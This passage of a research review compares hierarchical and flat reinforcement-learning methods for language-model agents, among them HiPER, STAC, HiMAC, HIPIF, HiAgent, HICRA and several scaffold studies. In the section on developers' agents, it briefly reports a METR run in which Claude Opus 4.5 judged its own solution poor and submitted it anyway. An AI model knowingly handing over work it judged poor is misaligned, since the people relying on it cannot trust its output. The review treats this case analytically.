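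The remaining 14-point gap between PPO in the HiPER format and full HiPER also reflects more than the advantage estimates. HiPER subtracts a small penalty from the reward on every KEEP turn to stop the agent from holding one subgoal for a whole episode. Without the penalty, HiPER's success rate on ALFWorld was 76.6%, lower than PPO's in the same format. With penalties from 0.1 to 0.5, it was between 90.9% and 95.3%. The figure in the table is from the best setting, 0.3.

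An agent can reduce the penalty by switching more often or by finishing sooner. Success is worth 10, and a successful 12-turn run with three SWITCH turns would lose 0.3 for each of the other nine turns, or 2.7 in total. The incentive to finish sooner might also help a flat agent, but Peng and colleagues did not test PPO with a comparable penalty for each turn.

### Subgoals that last a single turn

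Peng and colleagues report that HiPER's switching became more frequent early in training and then settled, with agents committing to a subgoal for several turns. Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, found a different pattern when they trained HiPER on other small models. On 55% of ALFWorld turns and 60% of WebShop turns at the end of training, the Qwen3-0.6B agent replaced a subgoal that had lasted only one turn. The average ALFWorld segment lasted 1.7 turns.

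Both findings can be right, since the switching rate can settle at a high level and the models were different. The KEEP penalty can't have caused the rapid switching, because Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues set it to zero. This makes the result more surprising, because Peng and colleagues had introduced the penalty to prevent agents from switching too rarely.

Their remedy, called STAC, changes only the advantage of the switch decision. HiPER first rescales these advantages within each batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. STAC then subtracts

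- 0.1 if the agent writes SWITCH when the current subgoal has lasted only one turn
- 0.1 if the agent writes KEEP when the current subgoal has lasted eight turns or more

For example, an early SWITCH with an advantage of +0.05 ends up at −0.05, so training makes it less likely. The rewards, the critic and the advantages for subgoals and actions do not change.

The table gives success rates in percent at each run's best checkpoint, averaged over three seeds.

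| Model and environment | GiGPO | HiPER | STAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, ALFWorld | 59.1 | 83.3 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, WebShop | 51.3 | 61.4 | 69.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ALFWorld | 12.5 | 28.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, WebShop | 1.6 | 1.8 | 17.6 |

With Qwen3-0.6B, early switches fell to 7% of turns on ALFWorld and 15% on WebShop, and the average segment grew to 4.0 and 2.9 turns, respectively. STAC's gain on ALFWorld was only 3.9 points with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model Peng and colleagues used.

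With only three seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the 8-point gain on ALFWorld is wide, from about 0 to 16 points. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues made eight comparisons with HiPER across the best and final checkpoints, and seven had p-values below 0.05. Only one would remain significant after a strict correction for eight tests.

Almost all of STAC's gain over HiPER on ALFWorld with Qwen3-0.6B comes from the two-object tasks, where success rose from 23% to 81%. HiPER's results on these tasks varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 31 points. On the other five task types, HiPER scored between 86% and 98%, and STAC did about as well. Replacing the subgoal almost every turn therefore did little visible harm when the task involved only one object. It may matter more when the agent has to finish with one object before turning to the next.

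HiPER also beat GiGPO by 24 points on ALFWorld, but its average subgoal lasted less than two turns, so long-lasting subgoals are unlikely to account for much of that lead. In one HiPER run, only 1.6% of the agent's turns at the end of training contained a valid switch decision, yet the agent completed 81% of its validation tasks. A high success rate is therefore poor evidence that an agent is using the hierarchy its designers gave it.

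Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues also tried each penalty separately. The penalty on early switching alone gave a success rate of 89.2% on ALFWorld, and the penalty on stale subgoals alone gave 84.1%, close to HiPER's 83.3%. Each penalty clearly reduced the behaviour it targeted, but three seeds were too few to tell whether the success rates differed. Quadrupling both penalties reduced early switches to 2% of turns, but the success rate fell to 87.5%, so longer subgoals aren't always better.

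They chose the limits of two and eight turns by hand and tested no others. The lower limit is two because subgoals that always last one turn don't form a hierarchy. For the upper limit, they divided the 50-turn budget by 5.61, the average number of subgoals in solved ALFWorld runs. This gives 8.9, and they settled on 8. The same calculation gives 14.3 for tasks that involve examining an object and 5.9 for two-object tasks, so a single limit can't suit them all.

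After training with STAC, the longest tenth of ALFWorld segments lasted at least 8.3 turns, right at the upper limit. Segment length partly reflects the penalties, and is weak evidence of the granularity an agent would adopt on its own.

Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues note that they didn't test simpler remedies, such as forbidding the agent from switching subgoals immediately after setting a new one. If that worked equally well, it would suggest that the agent needs to keep each subgoal a little longer rather than learn when to switch.

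### Writing the whole plan first

HiPER agents choose each subgoal when they need it. *HiMAC* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model write a complete list of subgoals from the task description before it acts. The model then works through the list in order and writes a special marker to mark each subgoal as finished. If the marker doesn't appear within a step limit, the software ends the attempt and penalises it.

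HiMAC has no critic. It uses GRPO's comparison within a group, and alternates between planning and execution:

1. The model writes several plans for the same task. It tries each plan once, always taking its most probable action, and training updates only the text of the plans according to how well they did.
2. The model makes several attempts with the best of those plans, and training updates only the actions.

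If one plan for the task "clean some cup and put it in cabinet" leaves out the cleaning, its failure counts against the plan. When every attempt follows the same plan, differences in outcome count for or against the actions. The separation isn't complete, because the same weights produce both the plans and the actions, so updating the plans can also change how the model acts.

HiMAC reached 89.9% on ALFWorld with a 1.5B model and 92.1% with a 7B model. On WebShop, it reached 83.4% and 84.1%. Compared with HiPER's published results, HiMAC did worse on ALFWorld. On WebShop, it did much better with the small model and about the same with the large one. A plan written in advance might be more reliable on WebShop because a shopping request already lists most of what the agent must do, though the two papers' training runs may differ in other ways.

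Jin and colleagues removed parts of the method from the 7B version:

| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Full HiMAC | 92.1 | 84.1 |
| Second stage uses a random plan from the group | 89.7 | 81.5 |
| Fixed number of steps for each subgoal | 88.2 | 79.8 |
| Plans and actions trained together | 85.3 | 74.8 |
| No hierarchy | 77.6 | 66.1 |

The version without a hierarchy is ordinary GRPO. It lacks the plan, the marker and the alternating training, so the 14.5-point gap on ALFWorld doesn't show how much each one contributes. The alternating training accounts for 6.8 points on ALFWorld and 9.3 on WebShop.

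In the version most relevant to boundaries, the agent still has a list of subgoals but moves to the next one after a fixed number of steps, whether or not it has finished the current one. This version kept about three quarters of HiMAC's gain over GRPO in both environments. Random cuts in BEACON kept almost none of its gain, probably because BEACON uses the cuts to assign credit. In HiMAC a boundary only determines which subgoal the model is following, and a model can often recover from a badly timed change. The published ablations don't include standard deviations, but the full 7B version had a standard deviation of 3.5 points on ALFWorld, so the 3.9-point drop with fixed timing there could be partly chance.

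### Folding away finished subgoals

*HIPIF* (Diao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the boundaries between subgoals to shorten what the agent has to read. At every turn, the agent writes a short reflection on whether it has completed its subgoal. If it hasn't, it chooses another action. If it has, the software replaces the turns spent on that subgoal with a brief record of the subgoal and its last result, and the agent writes a new subgoal and the first action towards it.

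In the 12-turn example, the agent cleaning a cup spends turns 1 to 5 finding and taking it. Those turns would shrink to something like "find and take the cup: you pick up cup 1", and the agent would no longer see that it had opened cabinet 1 and found it empty. This is harmless when those details no longer matter, but an agent that had noticed a second cup on the way would lose that information. Wrongly judging a subgoal finished also does more harm than in HiPER, because the software removes the details of work that the agent still has to finish.

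HIPIF trains with GRPO and needs no critic. Success earns 10, and the agent loses 0.1 for each of these errors:

- writing a subgoal that names no object or place in its surroundings
- ending a subgoal on a failed action, in a run that later succeeds
- getting the same result from the same action for the third time within one subgoal
- leaving out a required field

Training then rescales the scores within each group of attempts. If half the scores come from successful attempts, their standard deviation is about 5, so a penalty shifts an action's advantage by only about 0.02. If all the attempts succeed, the final reward cancels out and only the penalties determine which actions training encourages. The penalties therefore have the most effect on tasks the agent can already do.

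With a 3B model, HIPIF completed 96.1% of ALFWorld tasks and GiGPO 93.8%, a difference of about three of the 134 test tasks. The gap was larger on ScienceWorld, at 64.8% against 58.1%. HiPER scored well below GiGPO on both, with 88.3% on ALFWorld and 42.6% on ScienceWorld. In contrast, Peng and colleagues found HiPER ahead of GiGPO, as did Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues.

Diao and colleagues gave agents general templates such as "go to" plus a place, whereas HiPER's own prompts list every permitted action. Their description of the rewards also doesn't mention a KEEP penalty, without which HiPER did much worse in its original study. Still, the reversal shows that an explicit hierarchy doesn't reliably beat a flat agent with good credit assignment.

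Diao and colleagues tested HIPIF on ALFWorld with parts of the method removed. Removing both the subgoals and the shortening of the history reduced success from 96.1% to 73.9% with the 3B model and from 99.2% to 87.5% with a 7B model. Because they removed the two together, the ablation doesn't show whether HIPIF benefits from the subgoals or from the shorter history. Removing only the reflection reduced success to 87.8% with the 3B model and 93.8% with the 7B model, and removing only the penalties reduced it to 90.3% and 91.4%, respectively.

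Some of the 3B figures look unreliable. The version without subgoals has identical scores to PPO on all six types of ALFWorld task, which suggests a copying error. For the version without reflection, the scores by task type imply an average of about 82% on the standard test set, not the reported 87.8%.

The token counts also cast doubt on the idea that a shorter history is the main benefit. On ALFWorld, the full method used 16,600 input tokens per run over 16.5 steps, and the version without subgoals used 37,800 over 38.0 steps, so both agents read about 1,000 tokens per step. HIPIF saved tokens by finishing in fewer steps. The agent may still have benefited from reading a record of finished subgoals instead of an equally long list of raw actions.

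Two further versions of HIPIF would separate the effect of stating subgoals from the effect of shortening the history. One would keep the subgoals and the full history, and the other would shorten the history at fixed intervals without asking for subgoals. If the second did as well as HIPIF, the benefit would have come from the shorter history, and where the boundaries fall would hardly matter.

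## Whether to build the structure in or leave it to the model

HiPER beat the flat method GiGPO in two studies and lost to it in a third, so success rates alone don't settle whether agents should have an explicit hierarchy. The choice also depends on what the hierarchy provides, and whether a flat agent could get the same benefit with fewer resources or will get it anyway as models improve.

### Learning from rare rewards

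One argument for hierarchy is that it makes success easier to find. Jin and colleagues argue that the space a flat agent must explore grows exponentially with task length, and that its early mistakes carry forward. Kobayashi and colleagues' internal RL reduced this problem by choosing among codes that persist over multiple actions, instead of choosing single actions.

This advantage depends on having subgoals the agent can already carry out reliably. A flat language model may also succeed often enough without them to learn from its successes. In Peng and colleagues' study, the 1.5B model already solved some ALFWorld tasks in the ordinary format before training.

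Even when flat agents fail, the cause may be something other than the lack of a hierarchy. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied a simulated four-legged robot that had to get through mazes and push blocks. In their best hierarchical agent, a high-level policy chose a target position every ten steps and a low-level policy moved the joints to reach it. This agent did well on all four tasks, while flat agents made almost no progress.

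The researchers then trained a flat "shadow" agent on experience that was 70% its own and 30% from the hierarchical agent. It did about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse on the fourth, as long as its training added up rewards over several steps. A flat agent could therefore learn the behaviour from good examples, which suggests that the hierarchy had mainly helped to find them.

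Two simpler methods found such examples without a hierarchy. One alternated at random between an agent trained on the task and an agent trained to reach random positions. The other trained five flat agents on the task and let one, chosen at random, act for several steps at a time. Each method matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks. Switching agents every few steps usually worked much better than switching at every step. Much of the benefit therefore came from keeping to one course of action for several steps.

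Nachum and colleagues limit their conclusions to these tasks and designs, and didn't test whether hierarchy helps an agent transfer skills to new tasks. Credit assignment may also matter more for language-model agents than it did for the robot, since moving the cuts in CARL changed the results even though the final reward stayed the same. A similar test for language models would be to train a flat agent on a HiPER agent's trajectories with the subgoals deleted. If the flat agent did as well as the HiPER agent, the hierarchy would be useful during training but unnecessary afterwards.

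### Using subgoals to manage memory

A long trajectory fills the model's context with details that may no longer matter. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *HiAgent*, used subgoals to decide which details to remove. Their method needs no training:

1. The model writes a subgoal and then acts on it, with every action and observation for that subgoal in view.
2. When it judges the subgoal complete, a language model summarises those turns and states whether the agent achieved the subgoal.
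3. The summary replaces the turns in the context, and the agent writes its next subgoal.
4. If the agent later needs the details, it can call a function that restores them.

With GPT-4-turbo, this raised average success over five kinds of task from 21% to 42% and shortened the context by 35%. But on tasks that involved moving objects between rooms, success stayed at 50%, although the context halved.

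HIPIF's ablations couldn't separate stating subgoals from shortening the history. Hu and colleagues did separate them, on tasks that involved changing a car tyre:

| Version | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| No subgoals, full history | 10 |
| Subgoals, full history | 40 |
| Subgoals, finished turns replaced by the last observation | 30 |
| Subgoals and summaries, no way to restore details | 50 |
| Full HiAgent | 60 |

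Stating subgoals accounts for 30 points of the gain, and managing the history for another 20. Every figure is a multiple of ten, which suggests there were only about ten tasks, so some of these differences may come from a single task. Still, the version that kept only the last observation did no better than the one that kept everything, so shortening the context doesn't help if it removes details the agent needs.

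HIPIF also keeps little more than the last result, and its agents did well, perhaps because training taught them to work with so little history. Diao and colleagues found that base models couldn't reliably plan and shorten their history in this way without training. A version of HiAgent that they trained with GRPO scored below HIPIF on all three of their benchmarks.

The best reply from those who favour a flat design is that software can shorten the history without using subgoals. An Anthropic engineering post from March 2026 describes automatic compaction, in which the software summarises earlier parts of a conversation as the context grows. This doesn't require identifying where a subgoal ended. Directly comparing compaction with summaries made at subgoal boundaries would show whether the boundaries matter for memory, but neither study does this.

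### Plans that people can check

Stated subgoals also give a supervisor something to check. If an agent writes "put the cooled cup in cabinet" while holding a warm cup, the supervisor can see the mistake, even though the agent's next action might look harmless on its own.

Anthropic used this idea in software for building complete applications. One agent expanded a short request into a specification, a second built the application one feature at a time, and a third tested it. Before each feature, the builder and the tester agreed on how to tell whether it worked. One agreement, for a level editor in a game-making program, had 27 criteria.

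Stated subgoals help a supervisor only if the agent follows them. One HiPER agent often succeeded but rarely wrote a valid switch decision, so a supervisor would have learned little from its stated subgoals. Tests of the finished work are more reliable because they don't depend on the agent's account of what it is doing.

### The record of hand-built knowledge

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the best-known argument against building structure in. Over 70 years, Sutton argues, AI researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their systems. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and more general methods that could use much more computation overtook these systems. The examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, programs based on massive search beat programs based on human understanding of the game.

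BEACON's hand-written milestone rules fit the pattern well because they contain their author's view of how to divide the task. HiPER is harder to classify because it leaves the content and duration of subgoals to the agent, and so builds in much less knowledge about the task.

Sutton accepts some built-in structure. In the essay, he notes that modern vision systems still use convolution, and he recommends building in methods that can discover structure rather than structure people have already discovered. He was also one of the three researchers who introduced options. The essay is therefore a stronger argument against fixed lists of subgoals than against giving an agent a way to form its own.

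The argument is also based on history and concerns the long run, so a developer who needs a small model to work this year may reasonably accept a method that a larger model will make obsolete.

### Plans at the wrong level of detail

A fixed format can also divide a task too finely or too coarsely. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Coarse to Fine* by comparing agents that had no separate plan with agents given plans by GPT-4o with no extra training or by one of two trained planners. One trained planner always wrote a single level of detail, and the other, AdaPlan-H, decided how many levels a task needed. The table gives ALFWorld success rates in percent, in rooms that did not appear in training.

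| Acting model | No plan | GPT-4o plan | Trained, one level | Trained, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.7 | 20.9 | 52.2 | 59.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4 | 54.5 | 82.8 | 88.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.6 | 53.0 | 73.9 | 79.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.5 | 55.2 | 69.4 | 72.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.3 | 38.8 | 78.4 | 82.8 |

An agent that can already do a task has more to lose by following another model's plan. The GPT-4o plans lowered success most for the two models that did best without a plan, by 21 and 19 points.

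The main problem was probably the quality of the plans rather than their level of detail, though. All five models did better with trained single-level plans than with no plan, and letting the planner choose the number of levels added another 3 to 7 points. On the equivalent test in ScienceWorld, the adaptive planner scored between 0.3 points lower and 3.2 points higher than the single-level one.

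Supplied structure may help most when the instructions are vague. In *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026) gave recordings of 85 Google Slides tasks to Claude Sonnet 4. Each recording was either a flat list of clicks and keystrokes or the same list grouped under headings such as "Open text box tool". A fixed rule set the group boundaries, for example where the user moved to a new part of the screen.

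On 43 tasks with vague descriptions, such as "make this slide look more professional", success was 76.7% with no recording, 86.0% with a flat list and 90.7% with grouped steps. On 42 tasks with precise descriptions, it was between 85.7% and 88.1% in every condition. Most of the 14-point rise on the vague tasks, which Xing and colleagues emphasise, came from having a recording at all.

Grouping added only 4.7 points, or two tasks. The full results show that the agent passed both tasks without any recording and failed them with the flat list. Another six tasks, which the agent failed without a recording and passed with a grouped one, it also passed with the flat list. Grouping therefore avoided the harm done by a confusing list, but didn't help the agent pass any task that it failed in both other conditions. A difference of two tasks could also easily be chance.

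The experiment didn't include groups with arbitrary boundaries or groups without names, so the headings may have helped more than the boundaries. The agent also wrote its whole sequence of commands at once, so the result may not apply to an agent that reads a new observation at every turn.

### Planning that develops in flat training

If flat training produces the structure on its own, there is less reason to build it in. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) looked for such structure in models trained to solve mathematics problems, including some with images. It divided the models' text into planning tokens, which direct the solution ("let's try a different approach"), and execution tokens, which are all the rest, including calculations.

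They identified the planning tokens automatically:

1. Collect every phrase of three to five words from a large set of correct solutions.
2. Convert each phrase into a vector that represents its meaning, and group similar phrases together.
3. Count how many solutions contain a phrase from each group, and keep the most widespread 20% of groups.
4. Label a token as planning if it belongs to one of the remaining phrases, and as execution otherwise.

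Planning phrases are supposed to appear in many solutions but only occasionally in each one. The published steps check only that a phrase appears in many solutions, so a stock phrase such as "the final answer is" could also qualify. The learning curves looked much the same after the researchers removed 30% of the phrases at random, so the findings don't depend on a few particular phrases.

During ordinary reinforcement learning, the models at first became much more confident in their execution tokens. Some of the stronger models went through this first stage quickly or skipped it. Once that confidence levelled off, the models' planning phrases became more varied, while accuracy and solution length kept rising. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the causes of failed attempts, and found that planning errors fell more than other errors.

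They conclude that execution improves first and planning then drives further progress. The order is well supported, but the causal claim is less certain. Longer solutions have room for more kinds of planning phrase, so the variety of these phrases could be growing partly because solutions are getting longer.

They then changed GRPO to give planning tokens extra credit, a method they call HICRA. If A is a token's ordinary advantage, a planning token gets

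A + 0.2 × |A|

and an execution token just gets A. In a successful attempt with an advantage of 0.5, planning tokens get 0.6. In a failed attempt with an advantage of −0.5, they get −0.4. HICRA therefore favours planning phrases whether or not the plan worked, which encourages the model to keep trying different strategies.

With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, HICRA reached 73.1% accuracy on the 2024 problems of the AIME mathematics competition, compared with 68.5% for GRPO, and 65.1% on the 2025 problems, compared with 60.0%. With Llama-3.1-8B, HICRA did better than GRPO on four benchmarks and worse on two, by about two points at most. With Qwen2.5-7B, HICRA beat GRPO on all six benchmarks, but against ORZ, another flat method, it tied on four, won on one and lost on one.

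The main experiments didn't give the same extra credit to randomly chosen tokens, so it's unclear how much of the gain depends on picking out planning phrases. Uncertainty alone would not have identified the planning tokens. Most of them were among the 30% of tokens where the model was least certain what to write, but fewer than 10% of those uncertain tokens were planning tokens. A method that places boundaries wherever a model becomes uncertain could therefore place many where no planning occurs.

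These results support leaving the structure to the model, since planning improved without any hierarchy in the format or the reward. They also suggest that a little extra guidance can help. But as Wang and colleagues point out, the models' original training text contained many solutions written by people, so the models didn't learn to plan from scratch.

The study also does not show whether flat agents develop subgoals. A planning phrase marks a decision within a solution, not an aim that lasts for several turns, and solving mathematics problems involves no feedback from an environment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, argues that the difference between strategic decisions and routine execution is even greater in agents. This argument is a good reason to test HICRA on agents, but it is not evidence that HICRA works on them.

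### Larger models

If Sutton's pattern holds here, the advantage of an explicit hierarchy should shrink as models grow. The training studies don't show this clearly. HiPER's lead over GiGPO was smaller with the 7B model than with the 1.5B model on ALFWorld, but larger on WebShop. Both model sizes are small by current standards.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) reports success above 90% on ALFWorld with each of its main base models, and competitive results even with models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. The gap between base models also narrowed, perhaps because hierarchy compensates for a weaker model, though scores also tend to converge when they are all close to 100%.

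The best size-matched comparison comes from a different field. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tested systems that plan by predicting how a scene will change. On the shorter version of a task called Push-T, a hierarchical system with 94 million parameters succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 55% for a flat model with 44 million and 35% for one with 98 million. Results on a maze task were similar, so size alone does not explain the hierarchy's advantage. But doubling the size of a small model is a weak test of Sutton's argument, which is about general methods given vastly more computation.

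No published study seems to compare flat and hierarchical training on the largest language models. The evidence about those models comes from studies that change the scaffold but not the model's training.

### What developers' agents do

Two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, are prompted to keep a to-do list during long tasks. Claude Code can also start sub-agents to search the code or plan the next steps. The items on a to-do list are stated subgoals, but the agent doesn't have to decide at every turn whether to keep the current one.

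METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether Claude Code and Codex beat its own general-purpose scaffolds (METR, 2026). It compared them by time horizon, roughly the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete half the time. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a simple ReAct loop in 50.7% of random resamplings of the results, effectively a tie. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5% of resamplings. Neither difference was significant.

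The comparison with Opus 4.5 is more informative, because METR's scaffold for GPT-5 already includes an adviser that considers strategy before every action. But Claude Code differs from ReAct in many ways, and a benefit from its to-do lists could have offset some other weakness. In one run, Opus 4.5 followed a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway. METR suggests that the model may tend not to uncheck completed items. If so, a stated plan can also keep an agent on a bad course.

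Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found much larger differences. GAIA's questions require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models with three scaffolds: a ReAct loop, a planner whose plan the same model carries out, and a combination of planner, actor and rater. Before collecting data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold.

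The results didn't support that prediction. On the harder questions, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst scaffolds was 14 points when attempts that failed for technical reasons counted as wrong, and 28 points when attempts affected by a particular software fault were excluded. The scaffolds with planners did better on these questions. GPT-5.5's gap on the same questions was only 6 points, so the scaffold's effect depended more on the model family than on overall ability.

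These gaps don't measure the effect of planning alone, because the ReAct agents also had different tools, including a web browser in place of the search tool. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off. A separate planning stage may help a model more if it can't reason at length before it acts, so the gaps could be smaller in normal use.

The scaffold, the software around the model, can affect token use far more than success. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared three scaffolds with two models on 50 terminal tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, but tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times. Each scaffold also had its own typical failures, which appeared with both models. Some patterns in an agent's trajectories therefore come from the scaffold and would change if a developer replaced it.

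Anthropic's application-building software provides the clearest example of a stronger model making built-in structure unnecessary. With Opus 4.5, the builder worked in "sprints" of one feature each. After Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed the sprints, and the builder worked coherently for more than two hours without them. According to the post, every part of such software "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own".

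The planner and tester remained useful. Without the planner, the builder started work too soon and produced an application with fewer features. The tester still found missing functions, although it became unnecessary for tasks the new model could do reliably. An earlier attempt to remove many parts at once had failed to match the original system's performance. This evidence is one engineer's judgement of a few applications, with no success rates, but it suggests that models stop needing some kinds of structure sooner than others. Opus 4.6 no longer needed its work divided into pieces, but it still benefited from a separate step that decided what to build.

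### Discovering the structure and then using it

A middle course is to find the structure in a model's own behaviour and then use it for training or control. This fits Sutton's advice to build in methods of discovery, and it avoids writing a list of subgoals for every environment.

Several methods already build partly on structure the model has learned. Internal RL reuses switches found in a network's activations. HICRA takes its planning phrases from correct solutions and gives them extra credit. HiPER relies less on the model, because people noticed the segments and then designed a format for them.

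Tan and colleagues used trial and error to find how detailed a planner's plans should be. GPT-4o wrote five plans for each training task, each with three levels, from a broad outline to specific steps. They made three versions of each plan by keeping the first level, the first two or all three, which gave 15 versions per task. Llama-3.1-8B then attempted the task several times with each version. The version with the highest average reward became a training example for the planner, and if several tied, the one with the fewest levels was used.

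Klissarov and colleagues group methods for discovering structure by whether they learn from new experience, existing recordings or a large pretrained model. Language-model agents can combine all three. For example, Tan and colleagues used GPT-4o and recorded solutions to write plans, and used fresh attempts to choose between the plans.

One weakness of this approach is that structure found only in successful runs may come from the task. This matters less to a developer, because a subgoal boundary found this way can still be a good place to assign credit or summarise the history. A more serious weakness is that methods trained on a model's existing habits may reinforce poor ones.

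Discovered structure can also become outdated. Tan and colleagues chose their levels by how well Llama-3.1-8B performed, and warn that the result may be redundant or biased for models of a different ability. A developer would have to repeat the search for each new model, but software could do much of that work, whereas Anthropic's engineer had to remove parts by hand and judge the results.

A fair test would train agents of several sizes on the same tasks under four conditions: no segments, hand-written subgoals, segments discovered from each model's own runs, and an equal number of random segments. If discovered segments kept their advantage over both random segments and no segments as the models grew, that would be good evidence for using them as a compromise between building the structure in and leaving it to the model. If agents trained without segments caught up as the models grew, the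 structure would be useful only for smaller models.
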